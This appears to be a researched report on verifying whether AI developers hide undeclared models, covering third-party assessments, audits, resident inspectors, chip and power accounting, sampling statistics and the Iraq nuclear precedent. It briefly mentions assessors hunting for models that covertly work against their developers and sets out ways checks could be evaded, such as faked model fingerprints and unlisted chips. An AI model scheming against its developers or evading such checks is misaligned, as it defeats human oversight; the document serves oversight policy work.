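METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the broadest attempt. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models, including the unedited reasoning the models write before answering. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its secrets METR could publish, but none could veto the public report.

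The terms also let any company leave silently at any time before it approved the release of its non-public information. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether another started the process and left. A developer with a hidden model could have joined, seen what METR was asking for, and dropped out if the questions risked exposing the model.

Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR disclosed these changes only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't important to the assessment. METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, said in Axios' *The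 people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side."

### Was it really the best model?

An assessor who asks to see a company's best model cannot easily tell whether the company has complied. The best model can change during the assessment, as when Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to its staff eight days after METR's assessment period began. Which model is best also depends on what is measured. Anthropic's Model 2 was only slightly ahead of Mythos 5 on a general index but far ahead at substituting for researchers. An assessor looking for hidden research use should ask for the model that is best at AI research, and ask again on the last day of the assessment.

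Computing records would help check the answer, because they could show which models the research staff and their agents were actually running. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found developers vary in how thoroughly they track their internal computing. An honest company may therefore lack good records, which gives a dishonest one an excuse for not producing them.

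Interviews could also help if the assessor chooses whom to interview. If 20 of a company's 500 researchers use a hidden model, an assessor who interviews 30 researchers at random has a 72% chance of meeting at least one of them, though that person would still have to tell the truth about it. If the company chooses the 30, the chance could be zero.

The assessor can also ask whether the model is good enough to account for the company's results. Scher lists testing for "unexplained capability gains" as one way to monitor AI developers. If a company's next model is much better than an expert would expect from its declared staff, chips and AI tools, the declaration may be incomplete. This check can only be done once the next model exists, and it depends on forecasts that have often been wrong.

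### Assessors with desks in the office

Some assessors now work inside the companies. In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of its monitoring of AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face intrusion. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. By then, OpenAI had already told the public that the model existed.

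Access has since improved, mostly at Anthropic. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, which will publish its risk assessments. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, but Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

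OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September, but the programme OpenAI began in November is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, and two firms that study how models behave and work internally, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for models that covertly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms, which say METR will begin with misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

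These are useful subjects, but none of the published plans involves listing every model OpenAI runs or accounting for all its chips. OpenAI could therefore give the assessors everything they need for these projects without mentioning a model it wanted to hide.

The assessors might still hear about such a model by chance, but OpenAI's rules make that less likely. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee without prior approval approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

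Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher over lunch about a model that isn't on any list. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. That right would be valuable here, because outsiders could at least follow up on a publicly reported refusal.

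### How sure could an auditor be?

Financial auditors don't promise to find every fraud, and they distinguish between weaker and stronger forms of assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar scale for AI developers. The table gives the paper's January 2026 estimates. The dates for the two highest levels assume that significant investment would begin soon.

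| Level of assurance | Length of audit | What it could establish about a hidden model | When feasible | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | Nothing, because auditors largely take the company's word | Already | $300,000–$600,000 |
| Moderate | Months | Little, though it can expose carelessness and selective evidence about known models | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
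| High | Several years | Whether there were undisclosed major training runs, if computing records are good enough | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high | Continuous | Whether there were even fairly small hidden training runs or inference jobs | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The current projects at Anthropic and OpenAI seem closest to moderate assurance, in which auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Such an audit can catch a company that understates how much it uses a known model, as METR did when it compared the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Brundage and colleagues write that audits at this level can't detect "shadow" systems or undisclosed training runs.

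The step from high to very high assurance is especially important for detecting a hidden research model. Training the model might take a few months, but using it for research is mostly inference. A developer could truthfully declare the training run as an experiment and then conceal how much it was using the finished model. An auditor with high assurance should catch most concealment, but only the very high level explicitly covers small hidden inference jobs.

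Money is a smaller obstacle than the shortage of qualified auditors and the need for companies to give them much more access. A year of the most thorough audit would cost about $5 million, roughly what Anthropic spent on computing every 67 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Brundage and colleagues also say that somebody other than the audited company should pay for audits at the high level, and that an oversight body should see the unredacted reports. Both conditions would be hard to meet while companies can choose whether to be audited.

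The law is starting to require outside audits. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the act. But an auditor can confirm that a company followed its published safety procedures without searching its data centres for unlisted models.

### Inspectors who don't need an invitation

A government could place its own inspectors in AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978, and now has at least two at each. Federal bank examiners are permanently based at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Meat plants can't slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is there. Scher suggests placing full-time auditors in AI companies as one way to enforce a treaty restricting AI research.

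An inspector appointed by the state can ask awkward questions without worrying that the company won't invite them back. Surprise checks are also easier for a resident inspector, who is at the company every day. Charnock and colleagues point out that an unannounced visit to an AI company would be difficult to organise, because visitors need vetting, secure laptops and access to the right systems. A resident inspector would already have all of these.

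The nuclear comparison makes inspections look somewhat more promising than they are, because a team of 20 researchers, unlike a reactor, can move to another building and use a model in a data centre on another continent. Inspectors would have to be able to search the company's computer systems as well as walk around its offices. Scher proposes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, which inspectors would oversee, and regular statements from at least five employees in different divisions that no forbidden research is under way. Requiring similar statements that the company has no unlisted models could, like a detailed reporting duty, push a dishonest company to let more people into the secret.

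Long postings can make inspectors too friendly with the people they inspect. Regulators therefore rotate them, but each new inspector has to learn the company's systems from the start. Inspectors might also soften their findings if they hoped for a job with the company, which is a reason to make them wait before joining it. For a year after leaving their agency, some senior bank examiners can't work for a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar wait before an assessor can join a developer's competitor, to reduce the risk that the assessor takes trade secrets there.

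No government is publicly known to have resident inspectors at an AI developer. If a government had them, its officials might learn about a hidden model and keep quiet, especially if they had asked for the secrecy.

### How to check the chips

Technical checks could reduce the need to trust what people say. The developer would first list the location and identifier of every AI chip it owns or rents. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors visit the declared data centres and check the chips' identifiers against the list. Inspectors could also compare each building with its plans, since *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns of hidden rooms containing undeclared chips.

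Inspectors could also check the count by comparing a site's actual power draw with what its declared chips should use, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes. At Amazon's Indiana campus, 700,000 chips at 871 watts each would draw about 610 megawatts. A reading of 640 megawatts might mean about 35,000 undeclared chips. But chips use less power when they are less busy, so inspectors would also need to know how hard the declared ones were working. If they could estimate that only to within 5%, they could miss the 35,000 undeclared chips.

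Next, the developer logs which chips ran each job, when, with which model and for what purpose. A developer with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its logged jobs, idle time and repairs have to add up to that total. If they come to only 68.4 million, inspectors should ask about the other 5%. For rented chips, inspectors can compare the log with the cloud provider's own records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that providers already keep such records for billing.

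A developer hiding a model would fill the gap in its records with false entries, so inspectors need to pick chip-hours at random and find out what was running. They could calculate a fingerprint of the model, a short code derived from its weights, and check it against a list of declared models. They could also rerun a small part of the job on a computer they control and compare the output with the record. These checks would expose an unlisted model without anyone reading the researchers' work.

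Power and network sensors could monitor the chips between these checks, because chips that are training a model exchange data in a different pattern from chips that are answering questions. Ansari reports that software using such measurements has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Even at that accuracy, the software would produce many false alarms. If inspectors scanned 10,000 jobs logged as something other than training, and 100 of them were secretly training runs, software that was right 95% of the time about both kinds would flag 95 of the secret runs and 495 other jobs. Only about one alarm in six would be correct.

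*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would go further and let inspectors limit the connections between chips, so that the chips could run trained models (inference) but not train large ones. If inspectors still couldn't be confident about what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Those measures make sense for a treaty against training, but a hidden research model could keep working under the connection limits, since much of its work is inference.

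### What is ready in late 2026

| Part of the system | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | In commercial use, but each provider sees only its own customers |
| Counting chips and matching identifiers | Needs access to the buildings more than new technology |
| Measuring a site's power | In use for rough estimates, with no published false-alarm rate for detecting AI training |
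| Recognising types of work | Works with cooperative users, untested against systematic evasion |
| Secure checks of confidential models | Tested only on small systems outside normal production |
| Cryptographic proof of how a model was trained | Still a research problem |
| Tamper-resistant meters on chips | No working prototype |

The technology for secure checks has already been tested. Brundage and colleagues describe tests in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used protected areas of Nvidia H100 chips to keep each side's material hidden from the other during an evaluation. An inspector could use a similar method to check a model's fingerprint without being able to steal the model.

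Chip meters are much further away. H100s already count the calculations they perform, but the counters were designed for debugging, and someone who controls the chip's built-in software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chip companies had started in April 2026, inspectors could start relying on such meters sometime between late 2031 and spring 2034. He argues that the meters don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering afterwards.

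Many of the parts exist, but nobody has publicly shown them working together at a leading developer. The parts in the first three rows of the table would be enough to check a developer's total capacity fairly well. Finding out which models use that capacity would require random checks on the developer's own systems.

### How many checks are enough?

Suppose that 5% of a developer's chip-hours go to undeclared work and that each random check reliably recognises such work. The chance that one check misses it is 0.95. If the checks are independent, the chance that *n* checks all miss it is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one case is

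1 − 0.95ⁿ

With 60 checks, this is 95.4%. That figure depends on the share of the work that the developer is hiding, not on the number of chips, so 60 checks work as well for a million chips as for ten thousand.

| Undeclared share of chip-hours | Chance that 60 checks find it | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Over 99.99% | 14 |
| 5% | 95.4% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

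A few hundred good checks could reveal a secret project that used 1% of the developer's capacity. Subtracting known uses from an estimate of total capacity is far less sensitive. In the earlier example of residual compute, a project had to use nearly a quarter of the developer's capacity before outsiders could detect it.

The checks also have to take place while the project is running. If inspectors spread 60 checks over a year and the project lasts six months, only about 30 fall within that time, and the chance of finding the project drops to 79%. Logs that nobody can change afterwards would avoid this, because inspectors could sample the months they had missed.

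### What would make the checks fail?

Random checks of listed chips, however many there are, will find nothing if all the secret work runs on chips missing from the inventory. Splitting the work also helps the developer. Suppose four-fifths of the secret 5% runs on unlisted chips and the rest on listed ones. Only about 1% of the listed chip-hours are then suspicious, and 60 checks have a 47% chance of finding any of them.

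Unreliable checks are less of a problem if their errors are random. If each check recognises undeclared work only half the time, 60 checks still have a 78% chance of success, and 119 checks restore it to 95%. But the errors may have a common cause. For example, a developer might find a way to make one model produce another's fingerprint and use it every time. If there is a 50% chance that the developer has a method that always works, the original 95.4% chance of success falls to about 48%, and no number of extra checks can raise it above 50%.

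Checks can also raise false alarms at an honest company. If 1% of its chip-hours look suspicious because of a missing file or a mislabelled job, checking 60 chip-hours has a 45% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Inspectors would need a way to investigate these alarms without treating every clerical error as evidence of a secret project.

The hardest case is a log whose entries are all true but don't show how much AI research a model is doing. The log might record an hour of chip time that a declared model spent writing code for a named team, and a check might confirm this. But the code could be for a customer's website or for training the model's successor.

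To find that out, inspectors would have to read at least some of the model's work, including the company's most valuable secrets. Scher suggests that an AI reviewer could search code, experiment logs and research documents, then report only what matters for compliance. He warns that inspectors would have to be sure that the reviewer saw everything it was supposed to see and that nobody had manipulated it. The reviewer would also have to understand the research, and it might not recognise an important experiment if the hidden model were much better than it at AI research.

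If inspectors could solve this problem, random checks would be the best available measure of how much a developer uses AI for research. Suppose they examined 1,000 random chip-hours and found an unreleased model doing AI research in 300 of them. They could estimate that the model used 30% of the company's computing, give or take about 3 percentage points. Nobody outside the companies has a figure like that for any developer.

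### The lesson of Iraq

Nuclear inspectors learned in 1991 how much they could miss by checking only what a country declared. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected the nuclear material it declared. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. They found a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons, which partly used a method that most experts had considered obsolete.

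Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors had been visiting for years. Charnock and colleagues write that, under the ordinary rules, inspectors could go only to agreed "strategic points" within declared facilities, and officials from the inspected state could accompany them. Inspectors could check that the declared uranium was still there, but they had no routine right to look around the other buildings.

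Inspectors now distinguish between a correct declaration, in which everything listed is accurate, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out. Iraq failed mainly on completeness. A developer would fail in a similar way if it accurately described its public models while secretly running a better one in the same data centre.

In 1997 the agency approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. Countries that adopt it must declare more of their nuclear research, their manufacturing of sensitive equipment and certain exports. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building at a site they are already visiting. They can also take samples from surfaces, soil and water to look for traces of undeclared work. The protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

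Much of this could apply to AI. Chip manufacturers could report their sales, so that inspectors could look for chips missing from every developer's inventory. Inspectors already at a data centre could ask to see another hall at two hours' notice. They could also use tips from employees and intelligence agencies to decide where to look. In some ways their task would be easier than the nuclear agency's, because there are only a few leading developers and their main data centres are well known. A government can also compel a company on its own territory far more easily than an international agency can compel a state.

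The surface sampling used in nuclear inspections has no good equivalent for AI. Enriching uranium leaves tiny particles that can be found years later, even after a thorough cleaning. A chip that has run a secret model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions, and the main traces are logs, which the developer may be able to delete. Highly enriched uranium also has few peaceful uses, so finding it where a country hasn't declared any is immediately suspicious. An undeclared chip, however, could be a spare, and an undeclared model could be one of the many exploratory versions that developers train and abandon.

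Inspection powers may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives member states the right to demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which can't refuse, but Scher points out that no country has ever used it. Requesting an inspection means publicly accusing another government of cheating. Random checks at AI developers would avoid this problem if every company had to accept them, because a visit wouldn't then imply an accusation.
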